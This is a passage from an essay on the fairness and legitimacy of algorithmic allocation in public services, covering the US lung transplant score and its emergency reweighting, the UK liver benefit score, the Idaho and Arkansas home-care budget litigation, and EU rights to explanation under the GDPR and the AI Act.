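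According to OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score*, each attribute gets a rating between 0 and 100 per cent, and the score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its weight. The survival rating is the number of days the model predicts a patient will live in the first five years after a transplant, divided by 1,826. The urgency rating is (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) ÷ 24, where *d* is the number of days the model predicts the patient will live in the next 365 without a transplant. At the current weight, a fall in *d* from 350 to 300 adds about 0.6 points, and a fall from 100 to 50 adds about 5.6. Patients with blood type O, who can take lungs only from type O donors, get 4.72 points for blood type. Type B patients get 2.11, type A patients 0.29 and type AB patients none.

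The weights are easier to argue about as rates of exchange. A past donor's 4.72 points equal an extra 365 days of expected survival after a transplant. All else being equal, a 15-year-old predicted to live 300 of the next 365 days ties with an adult predicted to live only 20. Someone who readily agrees that children should have priority might hesitate over the second rate.

### Two patients and one pair of lungs

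Suppose two adults, Mara and Owen, are waiting when a pair of lungs becomes available. They have the same blood type, antibodies, height and diagnosis, and neither has donated an organ, so the table leaves out the points they share. Mara is sicker. The model predicts that without a transplant she would live 100 of the next 365 days, and Owen 250. With a transplant, it predicts that Mara would live 1,200 days of the first five years, and Owen 1,550. Mara's hospital is 600 nautical miles from the donor and Owen's is 100.

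| | Mara, old rules | Owen, old rules | Mara, new rules | Owen, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 9.74 | 1.83 | 9.20 | 1.73 |
| Survival | 16.43 | 21.22 | 15.52 | 20.04 |
| Placement | 8.10 | 8.84 | 9.75 | 13.20 |
| Total | **34.27** | 31.89 | 34.47 | **34.97** |

Mara would have got the lungs in April 2026, and Owen would get them in June. Between those dates, the network raised the weight on ease of placement from 10 to 15, cut the other weights in proportion, and replaced the old distance scales with a curve that drops steeply between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles. Either change alone would have left Mara ahead, by 1.8 points with the new weight and by 0.8 with the new curve. On the new curve, Owen overtakes Mara once the weight on placement passes about 13, whereas on the old scales it would have had to reach about 32. As with equal weights on need, desert and equality, a weight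 means little without the scale it is applied to.

Being 500 miles further from the donor than Owen used to lower Mara's priority as much as losing 54 days of expected survival after a transplant. It now lowers her priority as much as losing 267 days.

The previous lung score gave urgency twice the weight of survival. If the network had kept that ratio within the 47.2 points that the two criteria now share, Mara would outscore Owen by about 3.5 points, even with the new scoring of distance.

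### How the network chose the weights

The designers first estimated how much weight the existing policy gave each attribute in practice. UNOS, the non-profit contractor that ran the network's operations, did this by fitting a statistical model to thousands of match runs, the ordered lists of patients for particular donors. This method is known as revealed preference analysis.

In the second method, the analytic hierarchy process, participants compare two attributes at a time and say how much more one matters than the other. Suppose someone rates urgency twice as important as survival, survival three times as important as ease of placement, and urgency six times as important as ease of placement. The only weights that fit all three answers are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Most people's answers are less consistent, so the method finds the weights that fit them best.

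OPTN (2020) reports that distance counted for much more under the old policy than the participants wanted. The participants were also interested in moving away from the two-to-one ratio of urgency to survival, and the committee later gave the two criteria equal weight. Staff showed the committee how to express the choices as exchange rates.

A steward that learned its weights from past allocations would be using much the same approach as the first method. That method gave the lung committee a description of the old policy to compare with what people said they wanted. A system trained to reproduce the old match runs would presumably have kept favouring nearby patients as heavily as before, and nobody would have had an occasion to object.

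The public part of the exercise was small, with nearly 200 participants according to OPTN (2020). Transplant hospital professionals made up 44 per cent, patients 31 per cent, staff of the organisations that recover donated organs 9 per cent, other transplant, medical or research professionals 7 per cent, and tissue-matching laboratory staff 4 per cent. Only 5 per cent, about ten people, identified as "general public/other". The patient group of 57 included donors and families. Two-thirds of the group were transplant recipients or their relatives, and only 17 per cent, again about ten people, were transplant candidates or their relatives.

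The network's summary notes some variation in how the groups ranked the six attributes. But in a simple average over all participants, ten members of the public could have disagreed sharply with the surgeons without changing the result much. There were also only ten participants still on the waiting list, though they had the most at stake. The exercise is decent evidence of what the transplant community thought in 2020, but weak evidence of what American citizens would accept.

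It was also only advisory. The committee set the weights after simulating how different versions would affect deaths and transplant rates. The network took public comment in 2021, and the proposal went to its board that December.

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the first national and multicentre analyses, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. But transplant rates for type O patients fell after the launch, according to Neeraj Sinha, an employee of a transplant institution who commented in a personal capacity on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. The old policy had put patients with the donor's exact blood type first, and the simulations had underestimated how much this helped type O patients. The network corrected the blood-type points on 27 September 2023, about six months after the launch.

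### The emergency change

The reweighting that kept Mara from getting the lungs came about differently. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, documented a rise in allocation out of sequence, in which the organisations that recover organs depart from the ranked list. For lungs, the rise correlated with the introduction of the composite score. OPTN (2025) gives the agency's estimate that about 15 per cent of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024. The weights that citizens had chosen did not determine who received those lungs.

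One member of the lung committee explained that staff might skip down the list because following it takes so long. Hospitals have an hour to answer the first notification and then half an hour for each patient, so the first 20 patients could take at least 11 hours. The agency suspected that the score spread the top places among too many distant hospitals. More weight on distance would put fewer hospitals near the top and make the list quicker to follow.

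The committee looked at simulations of three distance curves. The one the board later adopted cut the median number of hospitals in the first 25 places from 16 to 14 and the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the margin of error. Transplant rates fell a little for children and perhaps for the shortest patients, who already wait longest and are mostly women.

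By then, allocation out of sequence was already falling. Twelve committee members recommended leaving the weights alone while they watched the trend. When asked which option they would pick if the board insisted on acting, nine chose the one with a weight of 15 and three abstained. Three days later, on 20 November 2025, the board adopted that option as an emergency measure by a vote of 30 to 2 (OPTN, 2025). A later summary, OPTN (2026), describes the change as a response to a directive from HRSA.

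The new weights took effect in May 2026, and the public comment period followed, from 20 May to 3 July (OPTN 2026). Patients and doctors wrote in to object. The surgical and medical directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital argued that the score already disadvantaged older people with scarred lungs, whose expected survival after a transplant is shorter, and that penalising distance would make this worse. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, objected that the board had bypassed the public comment period that normally precedes a major policy change. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, a professional body, strongly opposes the change, arguing that nobody has shown that the old weights caused staff to skip the list or that the new ones will stop them (ISHLT 2026).

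Sinha proposed taking the extra points for distance entirely from children, whose 20 points could fall to 15, arguing that no adult could overtake a child even then. Under the formula, however, an adult close to death can already overtake a child in stable condition if the two are otherwise equal. At 15 points, adults with considerably more time left to live could do so too. The proposal may or may not be the right choice, but it would deprive some children of a transplant.

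The emergency rule expires 12 months after its effective date unless the board adopts it permanently. Counting from 7 May 2026, the board has until May 2027. Its agenda for 20 August 2026 did not include a vote on the lung weights (OPTN, 2026).

Other organs have not followed lungs in adopting such a score. Larkin (2022) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* that the network ran the same kind of public exercise for kidneys. Weimer (2025) discusses proposals for kidneys, pancreases and livers alongside the one for lungs in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*. But by November 2025 this work was on hold, and board members discussed what the lung change would mean for restarting it. ISHLT suspects that the agency's worries about other organs influenced the vote on lungs. The August agenda had no item on extending the score to other organs. Meanwhile, researchers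 have started putting kidney allocation dilemmas to language models.

### Whether a fair process can justify the weights

Neither side in this dispute claims that justice requires exactly 10 points for distance, or exactly 15. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin, who had studied how American health insurers decided which treatments to cover, developed a view for cases like this, which they call accountability for reasonableness. They set it out at length in *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002).

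Daniels had already argued that general principles of justice leave some rationing problems unsolved. Most people think that doctors should give some priority to the sickest patients, but no accepted principle determines how much. Most also think that scarce organs should do as much good as possible and that everyone should have a fair chance of getting one, but no principle settles how to balance these two aims. In Schwartzman's terms, public reason is inconclusive about these weights. Daniels and Sabin conclude that people who cannot agree on the answer may still agree on a fair way to reach one.

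They set four conditions. Decisions and the reasons for them must be public. Fair-minded people must accept those reasons as relevant. Fair-minded people are those who look for terms that others could also accept, much like Rawls's reasonable citizens. There must be a way to challenge decisions and to revise them when new evidence or arguments appear. Somebody must make sure that the institution meets the first three conditions.

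The lung score does well on publicity. Mara can find out why Owen came first, down to the hundredth of a point, and can read what the committee thought of the rule that put him there. Even so, in February 2026, three months after the vote, patient groups wrote to the authorities to complain that the network had not communicated the decision clearly (letter published by Lung Transplant Foundation, 2026).

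Relevance is harder to establish. Distance is plainly relevant because lungs deteriorate in transit, but the board raised its weight so that staff would follow the list more often. Mara could object that she is losing points because other people broke the rules. The board can answer that patients whom staff skip also lose out, and have even less idea why. That is the right kind of reason, but it relies on a prediction that the new weights will reduce skipping. If they don't, Mara will have lost points without any benefit to those patients.

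The network's record on revision is mixed. The blood-type correction of 2023 is a good example of what Daniels and Sabin had in mind, and doctors can apply to a review board for extra points when the formula misjudges a patient. In 2025, however, the network did not invite comments until 13 days after the new weights had taken effect. The fourth condition has a problem too, because the agency that oversees the network had asked for the change and so could hardly judge impartially whether the network had listened to the objections.

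So the first set of weights has a much better claim to legitimacy than the second, although no criterion changed by more than five points. This fits the theory, in which a weighting's legitimacy depends on how people reached it.

That is also what critics object to. Suppose the committee had met all four conditions perfectly and then given distance 40 points. It would have published relevant reasons about cost and the condition of the organs, and it would have considered appeals carefully before rejecting them. A patient whose nearest transplant centre was several hundred miles from most donors would still have very little chance of a lung, and it would be odd to tell her that the quality of the meetings had made this fair. Estlund's coin toss raises a related problem, since a procedure can be completely fair and still have no tendency to reach good answers.

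A defender could reply that fair-minded people would never accept 40 points, but then their judgment about the outcome is what rules it out, and the process has to be checked against that judgment. I think Daniels himself could give the better reply, that fair procedure supplements principles of justice where they leave a question open and doesn't replace them.

Federal regulation already sets one such limit. According to ISHLT, the regulation says that where a patient lives or joins the waiting list should affect access to a transplant as little as possible. Giving distance 40 points would break that rule whatever the committee had done, while a reasonable case can be made for either 10 or 15. The procedure only has to choose among weightings that nobody has good grounds to rule out.

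### The British score for donor livers

An institution can also be open about its aim and still use a formula that serves it badly. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, began using a transplant benefit score to allocate many donor livers. The stated aim, which few people would call unreasonable, was to get the most life out of each liver. One statistical model predicts how long a patient would live with a transplant, a second predicts how long the patient would live without one, and the score is the difference.

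Attia and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, modelled scores for about 1,800 patients assessed in Edinburgh. Patients aged 25 to 49 were about as ill as those aged 60 or over on the standard measures of liver disease, but the older group's median score was roughly 1,300 days of benefit, against 700 for the younger group. Many younger patients would have needed very severe disease before an offer became likely.

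The main reason is that the models look only five years ahead. Suppose a young woman would live 20 years with a transplant and four without, and an older man would live ten years with one and one year without. She would gain 16 years in total and he would gain nine. Within five years, though, she gains one year and he gains four, so he comes first. In the Edinburgh data, both age groups had almost the same predicted survival after a transplant, a little under 1,600 of the possible 1,826 days, but predicted survival without one was about 860 days for the younger patients and 260 for the older.

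The score's defenders point to its results. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not fall. Attia and colleagues also note that the scheme made death rates more even across age groups, as livers moved from younger to older patients. The score was still in use in 2024, when both studies appeared.

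Those are good reasons for giving older patients more livers, but they are based on need. The public justification was benefit, and a 30-year-old who accepted it would have expected it to favour her. She could fairly ask the service either to count the years of life it had promised to count or to defend the priority it was actually giving.

The American lung score has the same five-year limit, but the doctors in Tampa make the opposite complaint about age. The formula does, however, score urgency, survival and childhood separately. An older patient can see where he loses points and argue that the factor should count for less, whereas a British patient's score combines need and benefit in a single number of days.

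## Home-care hours in Idaho and Arkansas: formulas that could not be explained to those affected

In July 2011 Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare sent disabled adults letters stating how much it would pay for their care over the next year. Some learned that their budgets had shrunk, but the letters didn't explain why. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the ACLU of Idaho's page about the resulting lawsuit, the department called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets" and refused to disclose its formula. By contrast, a patient in the United States who misses out on donor lungs can look up the formula and see how their points were calculated.

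The people affected qualified for a place in an institution but had chosen to live at home or in the community. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, lets states pay for care in these settings because it can cost less and be better for people. Idaho's programme had about 3,600 participants. Some sued in January 2012, and the case was still running in early 2026.

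### How Idaho set a budget

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how Idaho set each participant's yearly budget. Once a year an assessor visited the participant, talked to them and usually to a guardian or relative, and filled in a form of about six pages. For toileting, for example, the assessor chose between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support". Software then turned each answer into dollars. For a participant whom the court calls K.C., it started with a fixed $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach a final figure. K.C. then had to plan a year's services that cost no more than that.

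Anyone who saw these numbers could follow the arithmetic, but it is much harder to say why K.C.'s age should have cost her $3,190.68. The department had worked out the amounts statistically from participants' records for 2009 and 2010, which included the claims Medicaid had paid. Presumably the figure meant that people of her age had cost the programme less than other people with similar answers. The designers of the lung score also studied past allocations, but they then asked people whether they agreed with them, whereas Idaho made past spending the rule. Past spending is a doubtful measure of need, since a person who went without help in 2009 would have looked cheap to care for.

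The records were also in poor condition. The department began with 3,512 and threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. In another 643, the Medicaid number matched nothing in its systems. Many of the rest had missing or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. The department eventually loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733, about a fifth of the original number. It did not find out at the time why the other 265 had failed, but a later analysis showed that they lacked essential assessment data. One region had far too few records for its size.

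The department argued that 733 records were enough for a valid statistical result. That may be true of a random sample, but these were the records left after a series of errors. The department's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of participants too little, or between 360 and 540 people. The department answered that the average participant spent less than their budget allowed. The judge, B. Lynn Winmill, pointed out that this can be true while hundreds of people receive too little.

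Staff used to reconsider budgets on request and raised 62 per cent of those they reviewed, but the department then abolished these reviews. The figure suggests that reviewers often saw something the formula had missed, though it is not an error rate for the whole programme, because people with a reason to complain were presumably more likely to ask. The department also knew it should recalculate the formula every year but never did. A manager testified that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing and improving the tool during the lawsuit.

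Boise State Public Radio (2014) reported that Winmill's ruling cited severely disabled people whom the cuts had left unable to afford the therapy they needed. The ruling extended an earlier order against the cuts to everyone in the programme and returned them to their highest budget since July 2011. The ACLU of Idaho put the total restored at over $16 million (*Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*).

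### What the Idaho court required

The courts dealt with the notice letters before they dealt with the formula. Winmill wrote in 2014 that the department's notice offered "nothing more than the general explanation that several factors may have affected" a budget. The federal appeals court for the western states agreed in 2015 that notices had to give reasons, in enough detail for participants to prepare a defence (summarised in Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015).

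By then the department had to let participants see its formula, and their lawyers could examine how its staff had built it. Eppink (2023), a lawyer for the participants, told a United States Senate committee in *AI in Government* that they got access to the state's secret algorithms only through the litigation. The bad records, the missing tests and the staff's estimates of error came out in court.

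In March 2016 Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it took away people's benefits arbitrarily, violating their constitutional right to due process. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, judges in such cases weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the chance that another safeguard would prevent it, and the burden on the government.

He applied this test to a booklet of about 20 pages that assessors used to score participants' abilities and behaviour. They rated dozens of tasks, such as copying a circle or asking for food at the table, added up the points and transferred them by hand to worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at particular questions and answers but not copy them, and the department would not allow the booklet at appeal hearings, because its publisher feared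 losing sales and thought people would learn how to answer. Winmill found that nobody could prove a scoring error without the booklet, and that the court could protect the copyright by limiting how people used it.

He also examined the appeals, where staff rather than software made the decisions. Two managers reviewed every complaint and could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. No law or regulation defined the phrase, so the managers relied on their own judgment, and they gave no reasons when they refused. A service coordinator told the court that none of her clients could manage an appeal without help and that most could not read the notice. Of the participants, 859 had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative, and the department did not pay anyone to argue an appeal for them.

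Winmill ordered the department to write standards for "health and safety", to give people challenging a cut access to the booklet, to improve and regularly test the formula, and, before confirming a reduction, to find someone competent who would commit to helping the participant. He rejected the claim that the state had to ignore its budget limits. He objected to how Idaho had set and defended people's budgets, but left the state free to decide how much it could afford to spend on home care.

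### The replacement and its manual

The court approved a settlement in January 2017. Idaho promised a new system and aimed to have it ready within two years. Until it was ready, participants could keep their budget from before the disputed tool if that was higher.

A working group that included the participants' lawyers compared three assessments, and the department chose the Supports Intensity Scale. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) explains how it was supposed to work. An assessor and a participant would discuss 49 activities and try to agree on three ratings from 0 to 4 for each, covering what kind of support the person needed, how often, and for how much of the day. The ratings would determine the person's support level. The department would then look up a typical package of services for that level and living arrangement, and multiply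 the hours by the going rates. Participants would receive all their ratings and an explanation of these steps.

That was far more than Idaho had disclosed in 2011. But the publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, would not let participants see the manual that told assessors how to conduct the interview, even after a cut and even if they signed a copyright form. Yet it sold the manual on its website, apparently without checking who was buying. In August 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". According to the ACLU of Idaho, 20 states and the District of Columbia were using the same assessment.

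The publisher had already declined to renew its contract. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) accepts that nobody had foreseen the problem when they chose the tool, but holds the department in contempt for postponing the launch in 2022 without asking the court, after federal officials told it to run the old and new assessments side by side. Judge Winmill thought contempt was a close call and made the department pay the participants' lawyers for a year of monitoring. After thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

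In November 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who reports to the judge. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) invites participants to hear about the search for another assessment. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (January 2026) described the department as back at "square one" and suggested withdrawing money that legislators had set aside for services under the settlement. The participants had won the right to understand their next budget formula, but the new formula still didn't exist. Some of them would arguably have preferred the Supports Intensity Scale with a hidden manual to many more years of the old tool, even with the protections.

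### Arkansas takes the decision away from nurses

Arkansas also pays for help at home for people who would otherwise need a nursing home. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used their own judgment to decide how many hours of help the person should get. The state then replaced that judgment with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts patients by how much care people like them tend to use. It used about 60 facts from the nurse's assessment to put each person in one of 23 groups, then assigned the number of hours the state had set for that group.

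In 2018, Colin Lecher reported in The Verge on Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy. The new system had cut her help from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The nurses who assessed people could not tell them why their hours had fallen, because the nurses no longer made the decision.

Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas represented several recipients, and his questions revealed errors. A software company had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes problems. The state had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds of people and reduced hours for most of them. Other results came from the algorithm's design. Foot problems could increase a person's hours, but an assessor had recorded an amputee as having none because the foot was missing.

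De Liban's clients sued in federal court over the state's letters, on grounds like those in Idaho. A state court case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, stopped the algorithm on different grounds. State law requires an agency to announce a proposed rule and let the public comment on it. The department had published a notice about its new programme without disclosing that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against using the algorithm because the recipients were likely to win on this point. A trial judge struck the rule down in May 2018, and the state moved to a different assessment in 2019.

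The courts in *Ledgerwood* didn't need to decide whether 32 hours were enough for someone like Dobbs, or whether the algorithm was accurate. The state might have been able to keep the same algorithm if it had announced it properly and heard objections.

### Three sources of opacity

Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) distinguishes three reasons why people can't understand a computer system that affects them. Its owner may keep it secret. It may have so many parts that no one can follow the whole. Or it may be a machine-learning model that even experts can't interpret, because it depends on millions or billions of relationships between variables.

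Secrecy was the main problem in Idaho. The state withheld the formula, then the booklet, and the publisher of the replacement withheld the manual. The process was also fairly complex. A rating went from a booklet to a worksheet to a form, and then through software into a letter, and a mistake could enter at any point. Complexity was the bigger problem in Arkansas. Researchers had designed the sorting method and written about it, but a recipient could hardly have predicted how 60 answers would combine, and the state's staff did not notice that one of the most relevant diagnoses was wrongly coded.

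Both states used models that could be interpreted. K.C.'s budget was a sum she could have checked with a calculator if she had been given the formula, and a programmer could trace any Arkansas result step by step. So a government can't make its AI steward open just by choosing a simple model, though a simple model would help anyone who got access to it.

Both cases also suggest that neglect can be a source of opacity, one that Lazar does not list. Idaho's officials could have found out how many people the tool gave too little, but they never checked. Without that check, participants could have learned from a published formula what the department was doing, but not how often it went wrong.

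### Why those who govern owe explanations

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues that when one person can shape another's options and prospects but the other can't do the same in return, this threatens the second person's liberty and equal standing, and makes it harder for a society to run its own affairs. Such power can still be acceptable, but whoever holds it must justify what they do with it (substantive justification), how they exercise it (procedural legitimacy), and who gave them the right to it (proper authority). Even very good outcomes meet only the first requirement, so citizens would have reason to overthrow a wise and kind dictator.

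Lazar next argues that nobody can satisfy the last two demands in secret. Officials exercise power legitimately when they stay within known limits, treat like cases alike and face consequences if they don't. Citizens can't enforce any of this if they can't see whether it is happening. Authority depends on citizens granting it, which is much like consenting, and people can't properly consent to what they know nothing about. Lazar imagines a town whose residents agree that a computer will pick 100 litter wardens at random and keep no record of its choice. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some rubbish. Even if the computer did choose this person, neither of you can show it, and Lazar thinks the attempt to give the wardens authority has failed.

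He concludes that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to tell whether those who govern are doing so legitimately and with proper authority. Officials therefore have to be able to explain their decisions. They owe this to the whole political community, not only to the person whose benefits they cut, so they don't have to write to everyone about every decision as long as they can explain it when someone asks.

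Citizens need to know which rules the system applied and on what evidence, whether it would have treated a similar person differently, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and who was responsible. The explanation doesn't have to describe the inside of a neural network. Lazar suggests that the reasons should perhaps also be public in Rawls's sense, but thinks it probably matters more that they are on record, so that people can object to them. This is a weaker requirement than Binns's, since an official could put a sectarian reason on record.

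The two cases show why Lazar separates legitimacy from authority. Idaho's participants complained mainly about how the state had used its power, because they could not tell what had gone wrong or defend themselves. In Arkansas, the successful complaint was that the public never had a chance to discuss moving decisions from nurses to an algorithm, and explaining each result perfectly to Dobbs would not have answered it.

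Lazar's focus on the political community fits Idaho less well. Many participants could not have understood even an excellent explanation, and one that competent citizens understood would not have restored anyone's hours. Winmill's requirement that every participant have a committed representative helps them more than a clearer letter would. European lawmakers and philosophers such as Kate Vredenburgh have focused instead on the individual, asking whether each person has a right to an explanation.

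### Reasons that connect a decision to the law

A related argument about public agencies builds on the American philosopher Thomas Christiano's theory of democracy, which holds that citizens must be able to see that they are being treated as equals, because people disagree about justice, make mistakes and tend to favour their own interests. Agencies get most of their authority from carrying out legislators' decisions. Political theorists who apply this to machine learning conclude that an official decision needs reasons that link the law to the facts of the case, and that the person affected must have access to those reasons. They worry that the only reason available from a learned model is that the case statistically resembles earlier ones.

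Idaho's formula had the same weakness, although it was only a sum. Under the state's rules, the programme aimed to prevent unnecessary stays in institutions, allow as much independence as possible and improve people's lives. An extra amount for someone who needs total support with toileting clearly serves those aims. Taking $3,190.68 from K.C. because of her age might serve them if people of her age needed less help, but if they had merely received less in 2009, the deduction had nothing to do with the programme's purpose. After the court made the state open its files, participants could see the numbers, but they could not learn from the numbers alone how the amounts related to the programme's aims.

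### Whether opacity is wrong in itself

Suppose Idaho had kept its formula secret, but the formula had been accurate and everyone had received enough care. Lazar would still object, since he says that people who can't tell whether they are being treated as equals are not being treated as equals. But people can be treated as equals without being able to tell. A teacher might mark every essay fairly and never show the pupils the marking scheme. The pupils would have good reason to ask for it, but it would be strange to say that the marking itself had been unequal.

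Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, asks whether the growing reliance on algorithms in public decisions undermines their legitimacy. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, takes Danaher's argument from opacity as the leading case against algocracy, or rule by algorithms, and finds it too simple. Volkov argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights or failures to meet obligations to the public. Volkov adds that these obligations don't seem to bind algorithmic decision-makers as they do human ones, so critics of algocracy need a different argument.

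Much of the evidence from Idaho and Arkansas supports the first of these claims. In Idaho, secrecy left people unable to contest cuts and allowed bad data and untested amounts to persist for years. The Idaho court reasoned similarly when it weighed the booklet's secrecy against the risk that people would wrongly lose benefits.

Lazar could answer that nobody in Idaho could know whether they had been wronged until they saw the formula. Perhaps 85 per cent of participants had adequate budgets, but they had no good way to check this for themselves while the state kept the formula secret. This is a strong reason to demand openness from any government, even if secrecy only raises the risk of other wrongs. Part of the settlement reflects this by giving the public, as well as participants, the right to inspect the state's budgeting methods.

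Volkov's other claim has little force in these cases. The department owed K.C. a reason because it had chosen to use the software, and Winmill did not ask whether the software itself owed her one. Identifiable people who had installed an AI steward and could switch it off would likewise owe reasons for its decisions. If no one were in that position, Volkov's question about whether the steward could have obligations at all would become pressing. But K.C. would have the same interest in being able to correct a mistake, whether a person or an AI had made it.

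### Are human officials any easier to understand?

People often can't say why they decided something, and may invent a reason afterwards. If opacity makes algorithmic decisions illegitimate, most human decisions might seem illegitimate too. Lazar replies that citizens don't need to know an official's private thoughts. An institution can show which procedure its staff followed, what evidence they had, what rationale they gave and whether they treated like cases alike. It may still be unclear whether a stated reason is the real one, which is a serious problem for language models.

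The Idaho case shows that officials can fail this test as badly as software. The managers who reviewed appeals applied an undefined standard and gave no reasons, so even a participant who fully understood the formula would not have known how to win an appeal. Winmill treated the two failures alike and ordered the department to write down a standard and explain its refusals. Nurses in Arkansas may well have been inconsistent too, since two of them could have given the same person different hours. An algorithm that treated like cases alike would have been an improvement in that respect.

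Another objection is that people accept medicines that work for reasons nobody understands, so they should accept accurate algorithms too. Lazar answers that researchers can test medicines in controlled trials, and that patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, who want them to get better. In Idaho, nobody had tested the tool's results, the department had given participants little reason to trust it, and the state saved money whenever the tool set a budget too low.

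Human judgment could also allow for cases the categories didn't fit, even if nobody explained their reasoning. A nurse who noticed that an amputee had been marked as having no foot problems could have allowed the extra hours anyway. After Arkansas took that discretion away, the person needed a lawyer to get those hours.

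## The European right to an explanation

Disabled people in Idaho had to sue before they could see how the state had set their budgets. In the European Union, two laws give people the right to demand this kind of information directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a separate right for people affected by certain AI systems.

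### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly agreed. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand that a human review the case and can contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards. A parliament could therefore authorise an AI steward to assign flats, as long as it protected the applicants.

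Organisations that make such decisions must also give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the software or an account of why a person got a particular result. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, still called it controversial whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union have since made the requirement clearer.

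The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant whom the Court calls OQ. The lender refused the loan. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had worked out the score, the agency described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would have to explain the score, even though it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

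The same reasoning should apply to a government that bought risk scores from a company and had clerks sign the resulting refusals. The company would still have to explain its scores if the clerks nearly always followed them.

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged CK a poor risk in an automated assessment. An Austrian court found that the agency had not explained the assessment adequately, but the agency disclosed nothing more and the Vienna authorities declined to force it to. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that CK could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to CK's data. Neither sending CK the formula nor describing every step of the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested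 that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

The agency had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Under that rule, Idaho's health department could not have kept its formula entirely secret. However, the judgment only requires a company to explain its decision, and the company does not have to justify it.

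### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not reach, because it applies even if a human makes the final decision. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, people can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system of a kind listed in an annex to the Act, such as one that assesses credit or one that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

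It is less clear when people can use this right. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date. In July 2026, however, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems listed in the annex until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But the regulation did postpone the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk, so a benefits agency could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

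The Act's rules for high-risk systems also exempt those already in use before December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Someone whose benefit claim fails because of a system in use today may therefore have to wait until 2030 to rely on Article 86. Until then they would depend on the GDPR, which helps less if an official really did make the decision.

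### One refusal, explained in three ways

Neither law specifies exactly what an explanation should contain. Suppose a city's AI steward pays emergency housing support to anyone it estimates has at least a 50 per cent chance of losing their home within six months. It estimates Petra's chance at 42 per cent and refuses her claim. The city could explain the refusal in at least three ways.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the result. The city could find one by altering Petra's file and running the model again. It might tell her that with savings typical of other claimants, her estimate would have been 51 per cent and she would have received the money. It might equally tell her that she would have qualified if she had missed two rent payments instead of one, which would be terrible advice. Both statements could be true, and the city could produce either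 without understanding how the model works.

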